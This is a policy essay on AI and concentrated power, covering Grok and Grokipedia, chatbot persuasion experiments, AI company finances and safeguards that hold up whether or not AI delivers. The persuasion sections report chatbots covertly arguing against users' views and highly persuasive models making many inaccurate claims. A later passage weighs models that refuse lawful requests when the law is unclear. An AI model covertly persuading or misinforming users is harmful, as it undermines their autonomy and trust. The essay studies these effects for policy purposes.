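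In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared the two encyclopedias' biographies of 1,614 American politicians. They used a language model to estimate whether each sentence's author seemed to support conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republicans had a biography that read as more conservative on Grokipedia, but only about half of Democrats did. A biography's apparent conservatism rose with the politician's own, as measured by votes in Congress, and it rose about twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on the other encyclopedia. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' differences and does not favour a party.

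Their figures suggest that Grokipedia also leans somewhat to the right. They estimate that the biography of a politician exactly in the middle of the scale would still move right about half as much as the average Republican's. But their method can't distinguish an author who takes a politician's side from one who describes the politician's views at greater length. They also found no extra favour for 27 Republicans in races where Musk's super PAC had spent money, which counts against the simplest suspicion, that he uses Grokipedia to help his candidates.

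### How far a chatbot can change a mind

The largest experiments on chatbot persuasion had people talk to a chatbot that was trying to change their mind. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. On average, their views moved about 9 points further towards the chatbot's side than those of people who had no such conversation. Among people who talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained a month later.

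The number of factual claims a model made mattered most to how persuasive it was. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. Training a second model to pick the most convincing of several possible replies made one small model about 50 per cent more persuasive. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. The most persuasive combinations moved people's views by about 16 points, but 30 per cent of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, so the inaccuracy was probably a side effect of making so many claims.

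A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with elite debaters, including four world champions, who had prepared for hours and could win cash prizes. The models were 4.6 points more persuasive. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

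Chatbots' ability to persuade could concentrate power in the companies that build them. If two campaigns use the same chatbot, its owner can tilt the contest by deciding which positions it will argue for. However, in the 2025 experiments, extra training made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, so a campaign denied Grok's help could use a model of its own. That model would still lack Grok's place on X, where users already ask Grok about the news.

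### From one conversation to a whole population

An experiment measures the effect on people who have the conversation, but the effect on an election also depends on how many people have it and how long the change in opinion lasts. In the 2026 experiments, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. If 5 per cent of a population had such a conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.65 points at first and by less than 0.1 points after five to ten months.

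In September 2026 only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Anthropic's Claude concerned elections or voting, according to figures cited by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of those groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

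The quiet approach moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on the policy, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could easily have been due to chance. The researchers added features to steer people towards economic topics, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw the argument. People who were likely to see it more often did not change their minds more.

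Users also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it, although they sent about as many messages as other participants during the experiment, when they were being paid. The researchers conclude that a company would have to persuade openly to have much effect, which would be easier to detect and regulate. This is probably right if the company changes only the prompt and pushes a single issue. But it could also train a model to be more persuasive, or have it lean one way on many subjects for years. Eight weeks of argument about one policy is a limited test of those methods.

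In ordinary use, turning on X's feed algorithm moved an overall index of political attitudes by 0.12 standard deviations in seven weeks, more than three times the effect of the quiet chatbot. The ratio is rough because the studies measured different opinions in different groups. The reason for the difference is fairly clear, since users have to raise a subject with a chatbot themselves, while a feed's algorithm selects subjects for them.

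### Users can leave

In Hirschman's terms, X has little leverage over its readers, because they can get news elsewhere. Only a quarter of American adults say social media is their main source of news. People who post on X find it harder to leave, because they can't take their followers with them.

Some studies of other platforms are also reassuring. During the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no detectable effect on their political attitudes. Studies of Google's search engine and YouTube found little evidence that their algorithms trap people among like-minded views. But the Meta study tested only turning an algorithm off, which had no effect among X users either. It did not measure how the feeds had affected people before the experiment began. When other researchers paid people to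 stop using Facebook in 2018, their political polarisation fell.

Being able to leave protects people better from a chatbot that irritates them than from a feed they enjoy. In a study by Velez and colleagues, users grew less keen on a chatbot that kept returning to one policy. On X, people who had the algorithmic feed turned on were less likely to cut back on using the platform, even as their opinions shifted. Rival news organisations still exist, but the feed showed their posts less often to the people who stayed.

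### How much of this needs AI

Musk doesn't need AI to set X's rules, suspend accounts or post to a huge audience. He doesn't need it to control Starlink's coverage either. Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a request to extend that coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, where Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet. X's feed relies on machine learning, but of a kind that Twitter introduced in 2016. Only Grok and Grokipedia need recent language models, and there is less evidence that they have changed anyone's politics than that the feed has.

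If AI stopped improving tomorrow, Musk would lose almost none of this power. Grok's position might become more secure, because its competitors could not pull further ahead.

A collapse in investment would be a bigger threat. When SpaceX took over xAI in February, xAI had billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Semafor reported that in 2025 Starlink made an adjusted profit of $7.1 billion, while the AI business, including X, lost $1.2 billion.

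The AI business has since grown quickly, and its revenue overtook Starlink's in the third quarter of 2026, reaching $7.6 billion (Gerut, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, 2026). But part of that comes from renting computing power to competitors. Anthropic's contract alone is worth $1.25 billion a month (Axios, *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out*, 2026), which would be about half of the quarter's AI revenue if Anthropic paid the full rate throughout. In a crash, customers like Anthropic would probably cut back, while households would keep paying for Starlink.

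SpaceX could then stop training new versions of Grok and keep X, which costs far less to run. SpaceX's other shareholders might want to sell a social network that lost money, but they could not outvote Musk. He would keep X unless he chose to sell it or SpaceX did so badly that its creditors took over.

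## Which safeguards work whether or not AI delivers

Governments have to choose rules for AI companies before they know whether AI will become transformative, roughly repay its cost, or disappoint investors and bring spending down. A *robust safeguard* is a measure worth adopting in all three cases. A minimum electricity bill for data centres is probably one, because it protects households if a data centre closes and costs them very little if it stays open. A licence for training very large models is harder to judge, because it could prevent a disaster if the models are dangerous but otherwise mostly adds delay and paperwork.

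### Resilience and its critics

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for robust policies in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity did and to spread as slowly, because organisations take decades to rearrange their work. They worry less about AI escaping human control than about people using it for their own ends, and they list concentrated power and mass surveillance among the likely harms.

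Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument holds even if their forecast is wrong. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car crash from records of earlier crashes, but nobody has such records for AI disasters. Experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude, so the result of multiplying costs by probabilities depends mostly on a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience* instead, meaning a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working. Their "no regret" policies include protecting the free press, hiring technical experts into government, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They are more cautious about promoting competition and open-weight models, which would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

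That caution matters here because competition is the usual remedy for concentrated power. But many measures can address concentration without giving anyone a more dangerous model. Setting electricity tariffs or disclosing political donors, for example, doesn't change what an AI system can do.

Most critics of Narayanan and Kapoor dispute their forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that the most eager users set the pace of adoption, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The group also expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, after which slow adoption elsewhere would hardly matter. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, adds that events have already overtaken some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, including one about persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that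 chatbots beat elite debaters is some evidence against that prediction, but it concerned persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder than shifting an opinion. Progress in 2026 has been much faster than the phrase "normal technology" would lead most readers to expect. The essay still says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because defences have to keep up with attackers.

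The journalist Derek Thompson draws a different conclusion and supports "extraordinary" government limits on what companies may sell. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that governments could restrict nuclear weapons partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A ban would therefore work for only a few months, and prolonging it would require ever more control over what people may publish.

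Their explanation of why governments neglect resilience is the best part of the reply. A president acting alone can restrict a company, while resilience needs Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act. This counts against their own proposal too, since it would protect nobody unless it were carried out. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, from the research organisation RAND, gives some idea of the difficulty. In early 2025 RAND asked 24 American experts to rate 11 types of legal and policy measure. The experts had little optimism about most of the measures and became more sceptical over three rounds.

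### Radical optionality and "no regret" investments

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) think transformative AI may well arrive within ten years, yet they recommend many of the same measures as people who doubt it will. They want governments to avoid strict rules for now and build the ability to write good ones quickly. That means requiring companies to report on their most advanced models, testing those models, protecting whistleblowers, securing models against theft and hiring experts before an emergency.

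Winter and Bullock's proposal is "radical" because they want governments to spend almost unlimited sums on it. They argue that even a 5 per cent chance of improving a second Industrial Revolution would justify the cost a thousand times over. Narayanan and Kapoor distrust this kind of calculation because a large enough prize can justify the spending at any probability. Winter and Bullock also concede that their measures would "mostly be redundant" if AI levelled off. The proposal is therefore not robust, since it has almost no limit on its cost and is useful in only one future.

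Most of the measures are cheap. The reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to send an email every few months. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues) recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. That is about 0.01 per cent of what the five largest builders of data centres expected to spend in 2026. Government experts would also be useful if AI does not become transformative, because someone who can test an advanced model can probably also warn a health ministry that it will be unable to leave its contract on time.

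The usual objection, described in Bullock (2026), is that a government with a power will start to imagine problems that call for it. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers off their list for this reason, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), from Harvard, makes a more general case for restraint. It cites regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises, and argues that the law must not chase technology however fast it moves. That is a good reason to be wary of statutes about particular AI systems, but it has less force against merger law, utility tariffs and election disclosure rules, which existed long before chatbots.

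RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* programme also looks for "no regret" investments that would help whether or not a new risk appears. RAND's *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) reviews six possible strategies and ends with a set of no-regret steps. According to RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*, Mazarr also recommends building AI competence in the public sector, teaching AI skills widely and cutting bureaucracy. These measures would suit almost any future, but they're so broad that few governments would openly oppose them.

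In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that a country's gain from AI should be measured after subtracting losses from accidents and misuse, so a careful latecomer can overtake a careless leader. For example, if the leader gains 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents, while a country that starts two years later gains 90 and loses 15, both will have a net gain of 600 ten years after the leader starts. But Jackson deliberately leaves out how a country shares its gains. A country in which one company kept all 600 would do just as well on this measure, so resilience to accidents does not replace safeguards against concentrated power.

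In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman set out eight futures and ask which policies would work in several of them and which a government could reverse if it had guessed wrong. A government can repeal a reporting rule fairly easily, but it can rarely undo a merger and can't recall a published model.

### Choosing by the worst regret

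A government that can't adopt every safeguard needs a way to choose among them. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested a rule, now known as *minimax regret*, that doesn't require estimating how likely each possible future is. An option's regret in a given future is how much less it would achieve than the best option for that future. The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

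Suppose a government has time and money for only one of three measures. The illustrative numbers below are net benefits in billions of dollars over ten years, with regrets in brackets.

| Measure | AI transformative | AI useful | Spending collapses | Worst regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tested exit plans for public contracts | 30 (70) | 40 (0) | 50 (0) | 70 |
| Public computing | 50 (50) | 30 (10) | 20 (30) | 50 |
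| Licences for large training runs | 100 (0) | −10 (50) | −10 (60) | 60 |

Public computing wins, although it is not the best choice in any of the three futures. The exit plans are best in two of them but fall 70 short of the best choice in the third. An official who thought the three futures equally likely would choose the exit plans, which have the highest average, at 40 against 33 for public computing and 27 for licences.

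The result depends heavily on how much the licences would be worth in the transformative future. With everything else unchanged, the exit plans win if that value is below 60, public computing wins between 60 and 110, and licences win above 110. For example, if developers could easily get round the licences, so that they were worth only 55, the exit plans would win with a worst regret of 25. People can use the rule without guessing how likely transformative AI is, but they still have to guess how much is at stake.

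Minimax regret has an odder fault, because dropping an option that nobody was going to choose can change the choice between the other two. If the government struck the licences off its list, the best result in the transformative future would fall from 100 to 50. The worst regret would then be 20 for the exit plans and 30 for public computing, so the choice would switch from public computing to the exit plans. A lobbyist for public computing could therefore benefit from keeping the licensing proposal on the list.

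The rule is most useful for checking measures that conflict or cost a lot. Robustness is easier to judge, because a measure only has to be worth its cost in every column. The exit plans and public computing meet that standard, but licences do not. A government can usually adopt several cheap robust measures together.

### Twelve measures in three futures

| Measure | AI transformative | AI useful, roughly repays its cost | Spending collapses | Robust? |
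| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum electricity payments | Small gain | Gain if a site closes early | Large gain | Yes |
| Switching and interoperability rights | Gain while rivals keep up | Large gain | Gain while the supplier survives | Yes |
| Exit clauses in public contracts | Large gain | Large gain | Large gain | Yes, if tested |
| Disclosure of chip lifetimes and financing | Small gain | Gain | Large gain, if early | Yes |
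| Advance rules on rescues | Small gain | Gain | Large gain | Yes |
| Merger control for failing firms | Gain | Small gain | Large gain | Yes |
| Non-discrimination duties on infrastructure owners | Large gain | Gain | Gain | Yes, if simple |
| Public computing | Gain for research and testing | Gain | Gain if bought cheaply | Yes, at modest size |
| Political-spending disclosure | Gain | Gain | Gain | Yes |
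| Government shareholdings | Large gain | Gain | Loss | No |
| Training-compute thresholds | Large gain if current | Little | Almost none | Only for reporting |
| Safeguards against AI-assisted coups | Very large gain | Small gain | Small gain | Only the cheap ones |

### Electricity, exits and switching

A data centre that uses the power it ordered pays nothing extra under a minimum-payment tariff. The drawback comes if AI does become transformative, when a state may want data centres built quickly and developers may go elsewhere. The best trial so far is AEP Ohio's tariff, after which developers signed contracts for less than a fifth of the power they had first requested. A developer could try to avoid the tariff by splitting a 60-megawatt campus into three sites below the 25-megawatt threshold, so the regulator has to count related sites together. A developer could also sign through a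 subsidiary with no money, so Ohio's demand for proof that the owner can pay matters as much as the size of the minimum payment.

Switching rights, such as those in the EU's Data Act, are most useful when several suppliers are about equally good. If one company gained a runaway lead, its customers would still have the right to leave, but no comparable supplier to switch to. Suppliers can also weaken these rights by charging penalties for leaving early, or by offering discounts that a customer loses by moving one service.

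The NHS's break clause with Palantir was of little use because no replacement was ready. To address the same problem in finance, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has since January 2025 required banks and insurers to keep tested exit plans for the technology suppliers that their critical work depends on. No large supplier has failed since, so nobody knows how good the plans are. Organisations could easily get round such a rule by writing a plan and never really trying it. A health service could guard against this by requiring one hospital a year to run its operating-theatre schedule on other software for a week. That would cost money whether or not AI delivers, so it makes sense only for systems that an organisation can't do without.

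### Accounts and rescues

Companies could easily disclose chip lifetimes, since they know when they retire their chips. American companies already state the lifetimes they assume, which is how analysts noticed that these were getting longer. Companies could also publish the ages at which they actually retire chips, and list the leases and guarantees behind data centres that other companies own on paper.

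The main way to evade financial disclosure is to move debt off the company's books. After Enron collapsed in 2001, American rules required companies to put a special-purpose entity on their own books if they bore most of its expected losses. Banks then designed investment funds that they could keep off their books under this test. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of such funds' assets onto its books, although it had no legal duty to rescue them. A disclosure rule that covers only legal obligations would have missed this risk, and might miss it again if a hyperscaler felt bound to support a data centre owned by an investment fund.

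Rules limiting government rescues work partly by making lenders less likely to expect one, so they are useful before any crash. After 2008, the Dodd-Frank Act set out how the US government would close a failing financial company at its investors' expense. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, shareholders and bondholders lost their money, but the government protected every depositor, including those with far more than the insured $250,000. The rule about who must bear losses held up better in that crisis than the limit on whom the government would help. A law could allow public loans to keep an AI company's servers running during a bankruptcy, on condition that shareholders and lenders take their losses first.

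Officials could get around such a law by calling the rescue something else. OpenAI's proposed strategic compute reserve would make this easy, because buying surplus chips for it at boom prices during a crash would rescue the chips' owners.

### Buying a competitor that is about to fail

Competition authorities normally block a merger that would substantially reduce competition. American law has long made an exception for a failing company, on the grounds that its competition is about to disappear anyway. Under the authorities' merger guidelines, the companies must show that the failing one:

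- will be unable to pay its debts in the near future
- could not reorganise successfully under bankruptcy law
- has tried in good faith and failed to find a buyer that would harm competition less.

Any offer above what the assets would fetch in a liquidation counts as a reasonable alternative. Suppose an AI developer's assets would fetch $2 billion, a hyperscaler offers $10 billion and a small cloud company offers $3 billion. The hyperscaler cannot use the failing-company exception, because the small company's offer is a reasonable alternative. The developer's creditors would get $7 billion less than the hyperscaler offered, and they would certainly object.

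The rule suits AI well. A developer's models keep working after it goes bankrupt, so reorganising the company should often be possible. In the transformative future, the same rules would stop the leader from buying up the companies close behind it. Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to stop China from acquiring failed companies' intellectual property. That may be right for security, but it would leave fewer possible buyers and make it easier for a hyperscaler to say that nobody else wants the company.

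Authorities have more trouble applying the rule in a panic. In 2008 the British government allowed Lloyds TSB to buy HBOS, a failing bank, although the competition authority had warned that the merger could substantially reduce competition. Lloyds soon needed a rescue itself, and the government ended up owning about 43 per cent of it. The European Commission later made Lloyds sell more than 600 branches. Authorities would do better to decide before a crash which mergers among AI companies they would refuse, and to have public loans ready so that they don't have to choose over a weekend between a bad merger and a company's closure.

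Buyers can also avoid a formal merger. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid to license its technology without buying the company. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that this counted as a merger, but cleared it after finding no competition problem. Other authorities could interpret their merger rules the same way.

### Equal treatment and public computing

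A non-discrimination duty would require a cloud company to offer computing on the same terms to its own AI business, the start-ups it has invested in and their competitors. This would be most valuable if AI became transformative, because a company that couldn't get chips would be unable to compete. After a crash, spare chips would be plentiful, but the hyperscalers might own more of the data centres.

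The railways' common-carrier duties took decades to work. In 2015, Wheeler's Federal Communications Commission forbade broadband companies to block websites or charge them for faster delivery. A later commission repealed the rules in 2017, another restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. The European Commission did better against Google, which it fined €2.42 billion in 2017 for favouring its own shopping service in search results, but Google did not lose its final appeal until 2024. A cloud company could evade an equal-treatment rule by setting terms that only its partner can meet, such as a minimum order of 100,000 chips. A duty to publish prices and waiting times would be easier to enforce than a general duty to be fair.

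Public computing gives universities, small companies and safety testers access to chips that no hyperscaler controls. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 Nvidia chips, in 2025. CoreWeave alone had bought at least 250,000, so Isambard-AI is far too small to compete with commercial developers. Trying to compete would be a mistake, because a single 200-megawatt campus costs $8.2 billion and a government would lose much of that if demand collapsed. A system of Isambard-AI's size supports independent research whether or not AI delivers, and after a crash a government could expand it by buying cheap second-hand machines at auction.

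A public computing programme can become less public when companies supply part of it. Nvidia and Microsoft donated some of the computing for the US National Science Foundation's pilot of a national AI research resource, which began in 2024. Academics who learn on a company's donated cloud may well pay for it later, and a programme that depends on donations is poorly placed to study its donors. It can avoid most of these problems by owning its machines, or at least by running open-weight models on the machines it uses.

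### Donors and shareholders

Disclosure of political spending is useful in any future where companies want something from the government. The 2010 US Supreme Court decision that let companies spend without limit on elections also upheld disclosure rules, by eight votes to one, so their legal basis is fairly solid. The AI super PACs have shown how donors avoid these rules by giving to a non-profit or a new Delaware company that passes the money on. To prevent this, Arizona's voters approved a law in 2022 requiring groups that spend heavily on campaigns to name the original source of the money. Such a law would still miss gifts like Anthropic's, which may only free up a non-profit's other money for elections. Disclosure also does nothing about promises of future jobs, which Zingales thought companies relied on more.

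Of the twelve measures, only government shareholdings clearly fail. A stake bought in a boom loses its value in a crash and gives ministers a reason to rescue the company. Buying near the bottom is safer but still risky. In the 2008 crisis the American government made about $23 billion on the insurer AIG but lost more than $10 billion on General Motors. A government that wants a share of the gains could ask for *warrants*, which are rights to buy shares later at today's price, in return for tax credits or guarantees. If the company failed, the warrants would be worthless, but the public would have paid nothing extra for them.

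### Measures that depend on very capable AI

A *compute threshold* applies a rule to any model whose training used more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report on models above 10^26, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Thresholds are easy to check and exempt small companies. They matter most if models above the threshold can do things that smaller ones can't, such as help with a biological weapon. If AI progress levels off or spending collapses, few companies will train models that large.

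Winter and Bullock point out that thresholds go out of date as developers learn to do more with less computing. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched leading models after spending, apparently, less than $6 million on the final training run of its base model. That figure leaves out earlier experiments, but a $100 million threshold would still probably have missed the model. Developers can also stay under a limit by training a finished model further, which in Europe has raised the question of when a modified model becomes a new one. Winter and Bullock would let a regulator update the definition. An outdated threshold does little harm if it only triggers a short report, but if it triggers a licence requirement, it would burden some companies and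 miss others that were just as dangerous.

Safeguards against AI-assisted coups depend even more on how capable AI becomes, because they matter most once machines can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order. Winter and Bullock favour banning officials from using any AI system that fails tests of whether it refuses illegal orders. Such a ban might be the most valuable safeguard of all if machines ever ran much of an army.

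A rule that AI models refuse illegal requests would be difficult to apply in an ordinary dispute, because people often don't know what is legal until a court decides. A judge in California and an appeals court in Washington reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's exclusions of Anthropic, though under different laws. A model that refused whenever the law was unclear would refuse too often to be useful, but if it always accepted the government's reading, the rule wouldn't protect people from government abuse. Simpler measures, such as keeping records of what officials ask military AI systems to do and protecting staff who report abuses, are worth adopting now because they would also deter misuse of surveillance that already exists.

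### Where the safeguards conflict

Spreading access to AI weakens suppliers' hold over their customers, but it also helps criminals. A hospital that can run an open-weight model can keep using it if the supplier goes bankrupt, but an attacker can also run that model unmonitored. Kapoor and Narayanan propose defending against the later steps of an attack. Someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, whoever designed it. This approach is less reassuring for cyberattacks, which have fewer physical steps, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended.

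Developers could ease the conflict by giving defenders access to a powerful model some months before publishing it, so that hospitals and software companies could fix the weaknesses it found. But a government could require this only of developers within its reach, and no defence would make it safe to publish a model that was good enough at helping people make weapons. Whether to publish the strongest models therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. The decision is much easier for weaker models that are still good enough to run a hospital's records.

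Safety rules can also protect the largest companies from competition, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Exempting small firms solves this but requires a threshold, which can go out of date. Winter and Bullock suspect that the $100 million limit was added to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups, and that limit made the bill go out of date quickly. A limit based on a company's total spending or revenue would probably last longer than one based on a single model, since a developer that finds a cheaper way to train still has to report its revenue. Fist and colleagues require any new regulatory system to be unlikely to concentrate power in a few companies, which would rule out a licence that only three or four developers could afford.

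Breaking up a large company can cost customers more than it saves them. Suppose cloud suppliers overcharge by 5 per cent, as in the CMA's illustration. If a break-up removed the whole overcharge but raised suppliers' costs by more than about 5 per cent, and they passed this on, customers would pay more. This could easily happen, because the CMA found that the largest suppliers have lower average costs than smaller ones.

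It might be worth paying more for a supplier that could not overrule a ministry, but equal-treatment duties and switching rights would achieve part of that without losing the savings from scale, and they are easier to repeal if they turn out badly. If they failed, a government could separate a company's AI business from its data centres and keep the data centres together. The data centre business would then have no models of its own to favour, and most of the savings would remain. This separation would be much harder after a crash, when the company might be the only one still able to pay for the next generation of chips.
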